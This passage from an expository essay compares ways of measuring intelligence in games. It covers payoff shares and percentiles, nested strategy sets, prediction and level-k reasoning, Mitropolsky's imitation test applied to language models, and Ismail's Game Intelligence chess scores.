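| Disastrous option added | −990, 0, 1, 9, 10 | 0.999 | 0.8 |
| Second-worst option improved | 0, 9.5, 9, 10 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Squaring the payoffs lowers the share but not the percentile. It also changes the agent's preferences about risk, so the agent's capability may reasonably change as well. For example, an option that pays 10 with probability 0.85 and otherwise nothing is worth 8.5 on average, which is less than a certain 9. After squaring, it is worth 85, which is more than 81. The percentile could also change if the options included such gambles, as they usually do when an opponent randomizes. The percentile's extra robustness is most useful when each option has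 a certain result and the tester knows only how the agent ranks those results.

A weakness of the percentile is that duplicating an option can change an agent's score even though the agent has done nothing differently. A second copy of a worthless option raises the score from 0.75 to 0.8, and 96 more copies would raise it to about 0.99. Counting ties makes the problem worse. In a chess position where one of forty legal moves wins and the rest lose, a losing move has a percentile of 0.975, because 39 of the forty moves do no better, but its share of the attainable payoff is 0.

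Wolpert and Tumer's weights can correct this. If the two worthless options each get half the usual weight, the score returns to 0.75, but someone has to decide which options count as the same. The weights also affect what a perfect score means. Wolpert and Tumer suggest that an analyst could include only the moves an agent actively considers. A score of 1 then means that the agent chose the best of those moves. A chess player who never thinks of the winning move could therefore score 1 with a losing move.

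The share is unaffected by duplicates but depends heavily on the worst option. With a payoff of −990 available, even the agent that takes the payoff of 1 scores 0.991. A tester could add a button that destroys all of an agent's winnings, and every agent that didn't press it would look capable. The percentile of the agent that takes the payoff of 9 rises only to 0.8, and it would be the same if the button took away only one point.

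The last row of the table shows that improving an option the agent didn't take can also change the percentile, even when the best and worst payoffs stay the same. Wolpert and Tumer acknowledge that raising the payoff in one place necessarily lowers intelligence elsewhere, which makes the measure hard to work with. For a game with meaningful payoffs, the share seems the better measure, provided an agent might plausibly take the worst option.

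### Always playing rock

Both measures give a strange result for rock-paper-scissors. A player who always plays rock scores 1 on both against an opponent who mixes the three moves equally, but would lose every round to anyone who noticed the pattern. Against the equal mix, the highest and lowest attainable payoffs are equal, so every strategy is a best response. The condition for an *ε*-best response holds even with *ε* = 0, which makes the player's capability 1. The percentile is also 1 because no alternative would do better.

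The score is also unstable, and the share in particular can jump from one end of its scale to the other even when the strategies' expected payoffs barely differ. If the opponent plays paper 34 percent of the time and the other moves 33 percent each, rock has an expected payoff of −0.01, paper 0 and scissors 0.01. Always playing rock is then the worst strategy, so its share falls from 1 to 0 and its percentile from 1 to 1/3, although the player loses only 0.01 points per round on average.

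One could instead score each round against the move the opponent actually made. Rock then has a share of 0.5 against rock, 0 against paper and 1 against scissors, which averages 0.5 against the equal mixer. But every other way of playing also averages 0.5, so this doesn't distinguish the rock player from a better one. It also penalizes players for failing to predict moves that nobody could have predicted. Wolpert and Tumer note that even an agent that uses its information as well as possible will generally score below 1 on a particular occasion, because it does not know exactly what the others are doing.

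The more promising remedy is to use several opponents. Suppose there are three, who always play rock, paper and scissors respectively. The rock player's average share is again 0.5. A player who chooses among the three moves with equal probability also gets a share of 0.5 against each opponent, because the expected payoff is always 0. A pattern-spotter wins nearly every round of a long match against any of the three, so its average share is close to 1.

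The lowest share does separate the other two players, since it is 0 for the rock player and 0.5 for the mixer. Sourbut and colleagues use a minimum of this kind for their upper bound on capability. They divide each observed payoff by the best one available in the same situation and take the lowest ratio. An agent that always plays rock cannot get a high score by meeting one easy opponent if the observations also include opponents who beat it.

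### When the agent influences the others

A more serious problem is that holding the others' play fixed ignores the agent's influence on it. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, a player who plays tit-for-tat against a tit-for-tat opponent earns 30 in total, while a player who always defects against the same opponent earns 14. But if each round is scored separately, with the opponent's move in that round held fixed, defecting earns more whatever that move is. The defector therefore gets a share of 1 in every round and the tit-for-tat player gets 0, even though the tit-for-tat player earns more than twice as much in total.

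The scores are misleading because the opponent's later moves depend on the player's earlier ones. A tester can avoid this by fixing the opponent's strategy instead of its moves and scoring each of the player's strategies over the whole match. The best strategy against tit-for-tat is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the last, which earns 32. The worst is to defect for nine rounds and cooperate in the last, which earns 13. The tit-for-tat player's share is now (30 − 13)/(32 − 13), or about 0.89, and the defector's is about 0.05. The percentiles change in the same direction. Of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten moves, 1,015 earn no more than 30 and only two earn no more than 14, so the players' percentile scores are about 0.99 and 0.002.

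Both definitions allow this. Sourbut and colleagues define capability for strategies, and a strategy in a repeated game specifies a move for every possible history of play. Wolpert and Tumer change the agent's state at one moment and then let the system run, so their comparison includes the other agents' later reactions. The objection therefore applies mainly to testers who score moves one at a time.

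Scoring whole strategies makes the standard more demanding, since the best strategy against a given opponent may require knowing who the opponent is. Against someone who always cooperates, the best strategy is to defect in every round and earn 50, while the worst is to cooperate in every round and earn 30. The best strategy against tit-for-tat starts by cooperating. No player can score 1 against both, because a player must choose its first move before the opponent has revealed anything.

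But a player can learn from the opponent's reactions. Suppose a prober cooperates in the first round, defects in the second and cooperates in the third. If the opponent retaliated in the third round, the prober cooperates until the last round and then defects. Otherwise it defects from the fourth round on. The three players' total payoffs, with shares in brackets, are:

| Player | Against an opponent who always cooperates | Against tit-for-tat | Average share |
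|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 50 (1.00) | 14 (0.05) | 0.53 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 (0.00) | 30 (0.89) | 0.45 |
| Prober | 46 (0.80) | 31 (0.95) | 0.87 |

When the share is averaged over opponents, the prober gains from telling them apart, but someone still has to choose the weights. The defector ranks above the tit-for-tat player whenever unconditional cooperators have a weight above 16/35, or about 0.46. With raw payoffs, the threshold was 4/9, or about 0.44, so converting payoffs into shares hardly reduces the dependence on the population. Using the share also means assuming that players want only the payoffs in the table. The tit-for-tat player scores 0 against the unconditional cooperator because it declines to exploit someone who never retaliates, which may reflect preference rather than ability.

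An average of shares also treats 0.9 against one opponent as equal to 0.9 against another. Wolpert's *A Predictive Theory of Games* instead links situations through a parameter, *b*. It starts with a player who chooses each move with a probability proportional to e^(*b* × expected payoff). This player moves at random when *b* = 0 and approaches a best response as *b* rises. Any player who earns the same expected payoff as this player in a given situation is equally "smart" there, even if it chooses its moves differently. In the simplest version, a player's *b* stays the same when the opponents change.

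In the driving example, a car with *b* = 1 gets a share of 0.73 when the other car takes the motorway, where a mistake lowers the payoff by 1, and 0.998 when the other car takes the beachfront, where a mistake lowers it by 6. On Wolpert's account, the car is equally smart in both situations and merely makes fewer mistakes when they matter more, but measured by its share, it is much more capable in the second. Wolpert's approach seems closer to how people behave when they take more care over important decisions, but *b* depends on the scale of the payoffs. If all the payoffs double and the car drives exactly as before, its *b* falls to 0.5.

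The remaining difficulty is that an agent may influence which strategy its opponents choose. Suppose that in chicken, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves earns 1, and the one who swerves earns −1. Each driver earns 0 if both swerve and −10 if they crash. One driver has such a reckless reputation that everyone swerves, so going straight is the best response and earns 1. Another is so well known for giving way that everyone goes straight, so swerving is the best response and earns −1. Both drivers have a capability and a percentile of 1, because each responds perfectly to what the others do. Neither measure reflects how a driver's reputation affects what the others do. Similarly, the embedded agents that cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma because they expect similar agents to do the same would have a share of 0.

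A tester could enlarge the game again and treat the source of the influence as a move. Suppose drivers may throw away the steering wheel before they set off, and the opponent will swerve if the tested driver does this and go straight otherwise. Throwing the wheel away then earns 1, keeping it and swerving earns −1, and keeping it and going straight earns −10. The driver who keeps the wheel and swerves now has a share of 9/11, or about 0.82, instead of 1. To calculate this, the tester has to know how the opponent would have reacted if the driver had thrown the wheel away, which a record of the drivers' actual games would not show.

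## Intelligence as the range of strategies an agent can play, predict or imitate

Payoffs, shares and percentiles depend on which opponents an agent meets and how they react to it. Strategy-based definitions are meant to avoid this dependence by comparing what agents can do. The central idea is that A is at least as intelligent as B if A can do whatever B can do.

The main argument for this claim is that, in any game, A can earn as much as B against the same opponents by using B's strategy, provided that the opponents don't treat A differently. The argument covers each game and each opponent separately, so the tester doesn't need to weight them. For example, a rock-paper-scissors program that can play exactly like RandBot and exactly like FreqBot2 is at least as capable as both, whatever the population. But many pairs remain unranked. RandBot cannot spot patterns and FreqBot2 cannot mix evenly,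 so neither can do everything the other can. A tester who distrusts the weights behind a complete ranking may prefer to leave such pairs unranked.

How convincing the claim is depends on what "can do" means. It could mean that A can play every strategy B can, that A can predict B's moves, or that A can imitate B without B noticing.

### Nested sets of strategies

Jia, Rinard and Yang (2022), in *Mixed Capability Games*, give each player a series of strategy sets, L₁ ⊆ L₂ ⊆ L₃ and so on, in which every set contains the one before it. A player with capability *c* may choose any strategy in L*c*. A capability profile lists the capabilities of all the players, and the capability transfer function converts that profile into payoffs:

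*f*(*c*₁, …, *c*ₙ) = the set of all payoff lists (*y*₁, …, *y*ₙ) that occur in a Nash equilibrium when each player *i* chooses from its set at level *c*ᵢ

The result is a set because a game can have several equilibria. In an equilibrium, each player's strategy only has to be a best response among the strategies that player has.

Their main example is a game in which two players travel from left to right past gold sites and mines on two parallel lines. A player is on one line at a time, and its capability is the number of straight segments its path may have, so a player with three segments can switch lines twice. In the smallest version, the upper line has gold at the first position and a mine at the third, while the lower line has gold at the second and a mine at the fourth. Suppose gold pays 1 to a player who reaches it alone and 0.4 to each player if both do, and a mine costs 0.6. A player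 with one segment has to take the gold and the mine on one line. With two segments, a player can take one gold and avoid both mines, or take both golds and hit one mine. With three, a player can take both golds and avoid both mines. The capability transfer function is then:

| A's segments | B's segments | Equilibrium payoffs (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (0.4, 0.4) |
| 2 | 1 | (1, 0.4) or (0.8, −0.2) |
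| 3 | 1 | (1.4, −0.2) |
| 2 | 2 | (0.8, 0.4) or (0.4, 0.8) |
| 3 | 2 | (1.4, 0.4) |
| 3 | 3 | (0.8, 0.8) |

Jia and colleagues derive a formula that gives these payoffs for any number of sites. In the table, a player with three segments has the same capability in every row but earns 1.4 or 0.8 depending on the opponent, so the function keeps capability separate from results. Gaining a segment never lowers a player's payoff in this game, although gaining strategies does in some other games.

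### Limits on programs and memory

A definition of this kind needs a rule for which strategies a player has at each level. *On the Impact of Player Capability on Congestion Games* (Yang, Jia and Rinard, 2022) describes strategies as programs and defines a player's capability as the length of the longest program it may use. In one of the paper's games, players cross a network of roads, and a road may become slower as more players use it. Every junction between the start and the destination has a default exit, so a program has to list only the choices that are not defaults. In one example, a route of five roads has a program of length two, which amounts to "at the start, go to junction 2; at junction 3, go to junction 4; otherwise take the default exit".

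An older approach limits memory instead. Abraham Neyman in 1985 and Ariel Rubinstein in 1986 studied repeated games between finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of states. The current state determines the machine's move, and that state and the opponent's move determine the next state. A machine that always defects in the prisoner's dilemma needs one state, and tit-for-tat needs two. The best strategy against tit-for-tat in a ten-round match is to cooperate nine times and then defect, which needs ten states. Tit-for-tat cooperates in all ten rounds, so the machine cannot tell from its opponent's moves when the last round has come and has to count the rounds itself. Neyman used limits of this kind to explain how players could cooperate even in a match of known length. The sets of strategies are nested here too, because a machine with ten states can play any nine-state strategy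 by leaving one state unused.

Both limits are only rough measures of ability. Program length depends on the language, just as Legg and Hutter's complexity depends on the reference machine. If someone changed the default exits, a route that needed two instructions might need none or five. Length also ignores running time. A fairly short program could play perfect chess by checking every possible continuation, but no computer could finish running it. Writing down a list of a thousand random moves takes a long program, even though choosing moves at random takes no skill.

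A more basic objection is that having a strategy is different from choosing it well. A beginner who knows the rules of chess is allowed to make any move a champion would. If "can play" means only that the moves are available, the beginner is as capable as the champion. Jia, Rinard and Yang avoid this problem in both papers by assuming that the players reach an equilibrium, so each player already makes the best choice from its set. But choosing may be the hard part. Yang and colleagues show that a player in their network game can quickly work out its best route if it knows everyone else's, but that finding an equilibrium, in which all the routes are best at once, is as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method.

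### Seeing the payoffs more accurately

In *Limited-perception games*, Jia and Rinard (2024) give all players their full sets of strategies, but more capable players see the payoffs more accurately. A player with capability *c* sees a simplified version of the true payoffs *u*, written *α*(*u*, *c*).

Suppose *c* is the number of decimal places a player can see, and two options pay 0.47 and 0.43. When *c* is 1, both look like 0.4, so the player knows only that each pays at least 0.4 and less than 0.5. When *c* is 2, the player sees that the first option is better. In another version, the player sees the *c* payoffs that are largest in absolute value and sees the rest as zero.

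Jia and Rinard require three properties of any such simplification:

- Simplifying the payoffs at two levels, in either order, gives the same result as simplifying them once at the lower level: *α*(*α*(*u*, *c*₁), *c*₂) = *α*(*u*, min(*c*₁, *c*₂)).
- A player with unlimited capability sees the true payoffs.
- What a player sees always limits how large the true payoffs could be. Showing only the smallest payoffs would violate this condition, because a hidden payoff could then have any size.

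The first property means that the more capable player can reconstruct what the other sees. A player who sees 0.47 can drop the last digit to know that the opponent sees 0.4. The less capable player has to allow for everything the opponent might be seeing, from 0.40 to 0.49. Jia and Rinard assume that each player chooses the strategy with the highest expected payoff in the worst case consistent with what it sees. An equilibrium then consists of one mixed strategy for the less capable player and a response function for the other. For each set of payoffs the more capable player might see, the function gives a best response to that mixed strategy. This function can be infinitely large, and in some games no program can check whether a proposed equilibrium is correct. But some approximate equilibrium always has a compact description.

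This model explains one way a player can have a good strategy and fail to choose it. It assumes that the players know each other's levels and reason perfectly about what they see. It also assumes that one player's view is always a simplified version of the other's, which seems unlikely for many real skills. For example, one chess player may judge endgames better while another judges attacks better, and neither could reconstruct the other's view.

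### Predicting the other agent

If A can predict what B would do in any situation, then A could do the same in B's place, so A seems to be at least as capable as B. Prediction can be tested without listing either agent's strategies. In competition, an agent that can predict its opponent without being predictable itself also has a clear advantage.

For example, suppose B plays a sequence of numbers that follows a polynomial of degree *k*, and A can consider any polynomial up to degree *j*. If B plays the squares 0, 1, 4, 9 and A considers only straight lines (*j* = 1), A expects 2 after seeing 0 and 1, and no straight line fits the whole sequence. If A also considers quadratics (*j* = 2), the first three numbers are enough to predict the rest. In general, A can learn B's rule if *j* is at least *k*, and usually cannot if *j* is smaller. A's capability is again the size of a set, but the set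 now contains models of other agents instead of strategies.

Considering more models can make prediction harder. An agent that considers only straight lines predicts 10 after seeing 2, 4, 6, 8. An agent that considers polynomials up to degree four also has to allow for one that fits these four numbers but gives 58 next. It needs either a fifth number or a preference for simple rules to predict as well as the more limited agent.

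RandBot, a random number generator, is a harder case for this definition. If predicting RandBot means naming its next move, nobody can do it reliably, so no agent is at least as intelligent as RandBot. Any other agent could also rank higher by playing more randomly, even if this reduced its payoff. If prediction instead requires only the correct probability of each move, RandBot becomes one of the easiest programs to predict, because each move always has a probability of 1/3. But this doesn't solve the problem for PiBot, because a weak player who knows about the digits of pi can predict it better than a strong player who doesn't.

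Prediction also doesn't show that an agent knows which strategy is better. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, a player who always defects and a player who uses tit-for-tat may each predict the other exactly, so a definition based on prediction ranks them equally. Yet when each plays a third player who uses tit-for-tat, the defector earns less than half as much as the other. The defector could have used tit-for-tat too, but may have thought that always defecting was better.

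### How much each further level of reasoning helps

Predicting an opponent is more complicated when the opponent is also trying to predict the player. Economists often study this with a guessing game in which each player chooses a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. In the level-*k* model, level-0 players choose at random, so their average is 50. A level-1 player expects everyone else to be at level 0 and guesses 2/3 × 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player expects everyone else to guess 33.3 and so guesses 22.2. In general, a level-*k* player guesses 50 × (2/3)^*k*. The guesses approach 0 as *k* increases, and the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to guess 0.

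*Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) compares this with the cognitive hierarchy model, in which a player expects a mixture of all the lower levels. If a level-2 player believes there are two level-0 players for every three level-1 players, it expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, so it guesses 26.7 instead of 22.2.

To win, a player has to judge the others' level correctly, and a player who reasons too far beyond that level can lose. Suppose nine level-1 players guess 33.3. A tenth player who guesses 22.2 brings the average to 32.2 and the target to 21.5, and wins. If the tenth player instead makes the equilibrium guess of 0, the average is 30 and the target is 20, so the other nine are closer. The equilibrium guess loses because the other players are not at equilibrium.

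When the game has only two players, two-thirds of the average is always closer to the lower number, so the lower guess wins and 0 never does worse than any other choice. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) uses this version to identify people with high strategic ability, since it takes some reasoning to notice that 0 is the best choice. But a player who notices this doesn't need to predict the opponent.

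De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, used simulations to measure how much each further level helps. They describe the levels as orders of theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe and want. A zero-order agent expects its opponent to behave as it has before. A first-order agent works out what a zero-order opponent would do, a second-order agent does the same for a first-order opponent, and so on. For example, after a round in which both players chose rock, and judging by that round alone, the agents reason as follows:

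| Order | Expects the opponent to play | Plays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Rock | Paper |
| 1 | Paper | Scissors |
| 2 | Scissors | Rock |
| 3 | Rock | Paper |

Each agent also tracks how well the different orders have predicted the opponent, and can play as if it had a lower order. The agents' abilities are therefore nested like the strategy sets of Jia, Rinard and Yang.

In rock-paper-scissors, each match lasted 20 rounds, and the researchers averaged the results of 500 matches for each combination of learning speeds. First-order agents usually beat zero-order agents, and won almost every round when both learned quickly. Second-order agents beat first-order agents by a slightly smaller margin. Third-order agents had only a small advantage over second-order agents. When fourth-order agents played third-order agents, the result depended mostly on which learned faster.

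One possible reason is that rock-paper-scissors has too few moves. As the table shows, a third-order agent plays the same move as a zero-order agent. De Weerd and colleagues tested this explanation with a five-move version in which each move beats exactly one other, but the advantage still shrank. It also shrank in a five-round bidding game.

Their explanation is that a losing opponent becomes erratic. When a second-order agent plays a third-order agent, all of its predictions eventually fail, so it loses confidence in them and returns to zero-order play. It changes again when its predictions improve, and the third-order agent has trouble following these changes. Theory of mind was also less useful in another five-move version, where each move loses to two others. An opponent may have two equally good replies, which makes its choice harder to predict. De Weerd and colleagues suggest that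 less sophisticated agents could protect themselves by not always choosing the move they think is best. In simple games, remembering an opponent's past moves seemed to help more than modelling its beliefs.

These results suggest that an agent may gain almost nothing from adding more models to its set. However, the agents were simulated and reasoned in a fixed way, so the results do not show that third-order reasoning is generally of little use.

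Researchers have also used guessing games to estimate the reasoning level of language models. *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames* (2025) simulated 25 rounds of the two-player game with each model and compared the results with those of an earlier experiment on 132 students and 130 professionals. The researchers disguised the game's description because a model might otherwise reproduce the standard analysis from its training data. Playing like a person is a different standard from playing well, because any guess above 0 in the two-player game is a mistake.

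Srivastava, Cao and Wang found in 2025 that smaller models have particular trouble with stable recursive reasoning, according to *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) proposes that larger models make lower opening guesses, but that a model keeps the same level of reasoning throughout a repeated game. It also proposes that models respond more to the type of game than to its details. If that is right, a low guess may show only that the model has recognized a familiar game.

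Even a person's guess depends on what they believe about their opponents, as well as on how deeply they reason. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* found that people expect language models to be rational. Someone who believes this has a reason to guess lower against several language models than against several people, even if they reason no more deeply.

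### Imitating the other agent

An agent that can imitate B has to produce B's behaviour as well as foresee it. Mitropolsky (2026), in *What is Intelligence?*, bases an ordering of agents on this idea. It generalizes the Turing test, in which a machine passes if human judges cannot reliably tell it from a person. Here any agent can take the place of the human, both as the judge and as the one to be imitated. The experiment that compares A with B has three steps:

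1. The experimenter tells one copy of B, the judge, that it will talk either to another copy of B or to an A, with equal probability.
2. If the draw selects A, the experimenter tells it to pretend to be B.
3. The judge holds a conversation and then guesses which of the two it was talking to.

A is at least as intelligent as B, written A ≥ B, if the judge is right with probability at most 1/2 + *ε*, where *ε* is a small margin. A is strictly more intelligent if A ≥ B holds but B ≥ A does not. If the judge is right 53 percent of the time, A ≥ B holds with a margin of 0.05 but not with a margin of 0.02. Mitropolsky does not know what the right margin is.

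Mitropolsky supports the definition with an analogy from computer science. If no practical test can distinguish a generator's output from truly random numbers, the output can be used as if it were random. Likewise, if B cannot find any difference between A and itself, then A can do everything B can, as far as B can judge. He also argues that this test would not become less useful over time, as ordinary tests do when their questions end up in training data and models can learn the answers. If models learned about the imitation test, they might become better judges and better imitators, which would make the test harder.

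This definition handles the random number generator better than a definition based on prediction does, because it ranks the generator at the bottom. As a judge, the generator can only guess, so it is right half the time and every agent passes against it. When it tries to imitate a competent agent, a judge should quickly recognize its output as nonsense.

But the same reasoning applies to any bad judge. An expert mathematician who always answers "that was me" without paying attention is right exactly half the time, so every agent passes, including those that cannot add. A judge can also fail a capable agent. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) describes a B that asks for a password stored in all its copies. An A that has never met B cannot answer, so it fails however capable it is. In a variant of the test, A may first talk to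 a separate copy of B and can ask it for the password. A would still fail if B asked for a secret that the copy had not revealed.

### When imitation carries over

Suppose A ≥ B and B ≥ C. It seems to follow that A ≥ C, because imitating C is one of the things B can do, and A can do whatever B can. There are two gaps in this argument. B tested A only on the requests that B happened to make, and C may notice differences that B missed. Mitropolsky proves the result for a limited class of agents under three conditions:

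- While judging, an agent can consult a fresh copy of itself, and sometimes does.
- While judging, it sometimes asks the other party to imitate each of the other agents in the class.
- When someone asks it to imitate an agent, it behaves the same way whatever the conversation was about before.

While B is judging A, it sometimes asks A to imitate C. Because of the third condition, A then behaves exactly as it would in a test against C. A's imitation of C must look the same to B as B's own imitation, or B would catch A whenever B made this request. The two imitations must also look the same to C, because otherwise B could have a fresh copy of itself imitate C and use that copy's reactions to detect the difference. Since B's imitation fools C, A's does too. Mitropolsky acknowledges that this proof treats what an agent could do as something it will do often enough.

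The later paper replaces these assumptions with probabilities. Suppose A passes against B with margin *α*, and B passes against C with margin *β*. Then A passes against C with margin

*ε* = *α*/*ζ* + *β* + *γ* + *δ*

- *ζ* is how often B, while judging, asks the other party to imitate C and then continues exactly as if B itself were imitating C as a judge.
- *γ* is how much B's behaviour in this role can differ from that of a real C.
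- *δ* is the probability that A does a worse job of imitating C directly than of imitating B imitating C.

The theorem also assumes that B does no worse than chance when it does not make the request. If *α* = 0.01, *ζ* = 0.1 and the other three terms are 0.02 each, the margin is 0.16. If B makes the request only once in a hundred conversations, *α*/*ζ* alone is 1. The theorem then guarantees nothing, because no judge can beat chance by more than 0.5.

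The required accuracy would also be difficult to verify. Mitropolsky and colleagues calculate that a final margin of *ε* is guaranteed if, among other conditions, *α* is at most *ε*²/4. For *ε* = 0.1, B can be right at most 50.25 percent of the time. A tester would need about 40,000 conversations to reduce the standard error of that percentage to a quarter of a percentage point. The theorem is simpler if the same third agent judges every comparison, because no judge then has to behave like another.

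### Imitation tests on language models

The May paper reports the experiments that Mitropolsky promised in March, which tested nine language models. Scores computed from the imitation games alone sorted the models into clear tiers that agreed with standard benchmarks. In one conversation, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro pretended to be Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The judge, a real Claude, accused it of exaggerating Claude's manner. When Gemini admitted this, the judge took the admission as typical of Claude and was fooled.

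That exchange was about style, which is a weakness in a test of intelligence. A model could pass by copying another's manner without having its ability, or fail because it didn't know the manner well. In the transcripts, judges used stylistic clues as well as questions about science, mathematics and logic. When the researchers told the judges to ignore identity and surface style and ask substantive questions, most of the relationships between models held, although some models' results changed. The agreement with benchmarks is encouraging, but all nine models came from the same period and had probably encountered text by or about one another. The test might work less well on agents that haven't.

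*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) provides more direct evidence that imitation is connected with ability. In its experiment, a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, learned to write answers that a stronger model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, would mistake for its own. The only reward was the probability that DeepSeek claimed the answer, and the small model never saw a correct answer or one written by DeepSeek. Its accuracy on new questions still rose in all four subjects, by 12.4 percentage points in commonsense reasoning, 13.0 in mathematics, 5.4 in programming and 11.9 in database queries.

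The training worked because DeepSeek was more likely to claim correct answers as its own. Changing whether an answer was correct affected the reward much more than adding a formatting prefix. But the conditions were favourable, since every question had a checkable answer and the researchers had confirmed beforehand that DeepSeek was much better than the small model at all four subjects. Even so, DeepSeek claimed only 34.7 percent of its own answers to the commonsense questions. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* notes that earlier studies disagree about whether language models can recognize their own writing. If a model cannot, nearly any agent that writes plausibly could pass a test judged by that model.

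Passing the test also doesn't show that an agent would choose to behave like the one it can imitate, because the experimenter tells it to imitate. Suppose A can imitate a tit-for-tat player perfectly when asked, but always defects when left to itself. By Mitropolsky's definition, A is at least as intelligent as the tit-for-tat player, even though A would earn far less than that player against a tit-for-tat opponent if left to itself.

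## Judging the strategy itself by its mistakes and weaknesses

What an agent does on its own may differ from what it can do when instructed, so another strategy-based approach examines the strategy it actually plays. Results are an unreliable guide to the quality of that strategy because they also depend on the opponent. One chess player can play badly for forty moves and win because the opponent overlooks a checkmate, while another plays almost perfectly and loses to a champion. Anyone can tell the two apart by checking their moves with a strong chess program. Some measures formalize this by adding up a player's mistakes, and others by searching for the opponent against which the player's strategy would do worst.

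### Adding up the mistakes in a game

Ismail (2023), in *Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge*, proposes a score called Game Intelligence. Mehmet Ismail, an economist at King's College London, now uses the name Mehmet Mars Seven. The score depends on the moves, the result and the evaluations of a reference machine, which in chess is a strong program. With 1 point for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a defeat, it takes three steps:

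- The expected point loss of a move is the expected points after the reference machine's best move, minus the expected points after the move the player made.
- The game point loss is the sum of these losses over all the player's moves in the game.
- The raw score is the result minus the game point loss.

Chess programs usually report mistakes in hundredths of a pawn. Expected points are more informative because the same material matters more in some positions than in others. Losing a pawn in a level position might reduce a player's expected points from 0.5 to 0.35, but a player who is a queen ahead can lose a pawn and still expect 0.99 points.

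The table gives the raw scores for three games. Its last column shows how many points the opponent must have lost through mistakes.

| Result | Game point loss | Raw score | Opponent's game point loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Draw | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Defeat | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

The last column follows from the first two. Each player starts with about 0.5 expected points, and every mistake transfers some of them to the other player. If the machine's evaluation changes only through mistakes, a player's result is therefore 0.5, minus the player's own losses, plus the opponent's. Subtracting the player's losses once more gives

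raw score = 0.5 − 2 × (own losses) + (opponent's losses)

Game Intelligence counts the player's own mistakes twice and the opponent's once, so it is not a pure measure of how well someone played. Two flawless players draw and score 0.5 each, less than the careless winner in the table. Two players who agree to a draw after a few moves also score about 0.5 each, although they have shown almost nothing of how well they play.

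In an article on the Norway Chess tournament, Ismail argues that chess requires creativity as well as precision, and gives an example in which Wesley So had the lower point loss but Hikaru Nakamura had the higher Game Intelligence. Nakamura's higher score is reasonable if his moves set problems that led his opponent into mistakes. But the score would be the same if the opponent had made those mistakes unprompted, and a single game rarely shows whether the moves caused them.

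The last step converts raw scores to a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, like the one used for IQ. According to Norway Chess, about two-thirds of players fall between 85 and 115, and winners of major tournaments often reach 160 or more.

Ismail applied the method to more than a billion chess moves, over a million of them by the top 20 grandmasters in history. Magnus Carlsen has the highest score in the world championship games. King's College London's *Academic brings research insights to global audience* (2025) gives his score as 161, about four standard deviations above the mean, but names Viswanathan Anand as the most accurate player. Both can be true because, under the formula above, a slightly less accurate player scores higher if the opponents make enough extra mistakes.

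Stockfish has the highest score among chess programs. *Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge* gives its best version 178 in one table and 172 in another. Both scores look surprisingly close to Carlsen's, given that Stockfish would easily beat him in a match. But Stockfish earned its score against other programs, which make few mistakes, while Carlsen earned his against people. So although the scores are on one scale, they don't predict the result of a match between the two.

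### When the player knows more than the reference machine

Players scored this way might try to raise their scores instead of trying to win. Ismail therefore introduces "gamingproofness", which in effect requires that players cannot raise their scores by choosing moves they believe to be worse. It is a practical, computational version of strategy-proofness, the property that nobody can gain from a mechanism by misrepresenting their preferences.

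Game Intelligence has this property when the player and the reference machine agree about the position, so the player does best by playing well. A move that gives up 0.1 expected points then lowers the expected result by 0.1 and adds 0.1 to the game point loss, for a total loss of 0.2.

The property can fail when the player understands the position better than the machine. Imagine that the machine's favourite move really is worth 0.6 expected points. The player has found a sacrifice that is worth 0.8, but the machine values it at 0.3. If the player makes the sacrifice, the machine records a loss of 0.3. The expected raw score is then 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, compared with 0.6 for the favourite move, so a player who cares about the score should reject the better move. (This assumes that the machine discovers its error only after the opponent's reply and counts the change as the opponent's mistake.)

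Setting a trap creates a similar conflict. Suppose a move would lose 0.2 expected points against perfect replies, but this opponent is so likely to make a mistake that the move raises the player's actual expected result by 0.15. The trap still lowers the expected raw score by 0.05. Scoring moves against perfect replies therefore discourages players from using what they know about their opponents, which is the pattern-spotter's whole skill. Ismail's framework allows the players' strength as an input, so a machine could instead estimate what each move is worth between these particular players.

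If the machine finds that a player's move was better than its own choice only after the move is made, the player's loss is negative. For example, the machine may rate its own best move at 0.50 and the player's move lower. After the player moves, the machine can look further ahead from the new position and may raise its evaluation to 0.53, which gives a loss of −0.03. This happens only occasionally with human players, but a top program judged by a weaker one can find better moves so regularly that its losses over a whole game add up to less than zero. Negative losses raise the score, so the score does reflect that the player is better than the machine, but not by how much, because the machine detects only the improvements it can recognize one move later.

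### Rating chess players by their moves

Ismail's score belongs to a longer tradition in chess. In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (2011), Kenneth Regan and Guy Haworth rated players only by their moves, not their results. They modelled a player who is less likely to choose a move the further it falls below the best one, much like the player in Wolpert's definition. One parameter describes how well the player notices small differences between moves, and another describes how consistently the player avoids large mistakes. They fitted these parameters to games by players of known strength and could then estimate the strength of anyone whose moves they had.

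The estimate uses the same scale as Elo ratings, which chess organizations calculate from results, so the two can be compared directly. Oxera's *Computer move?* describes how Regan uses this comparison to look for cheating. A player whose moves imply a rating much higher than their Elo rating may be getting help from a program.

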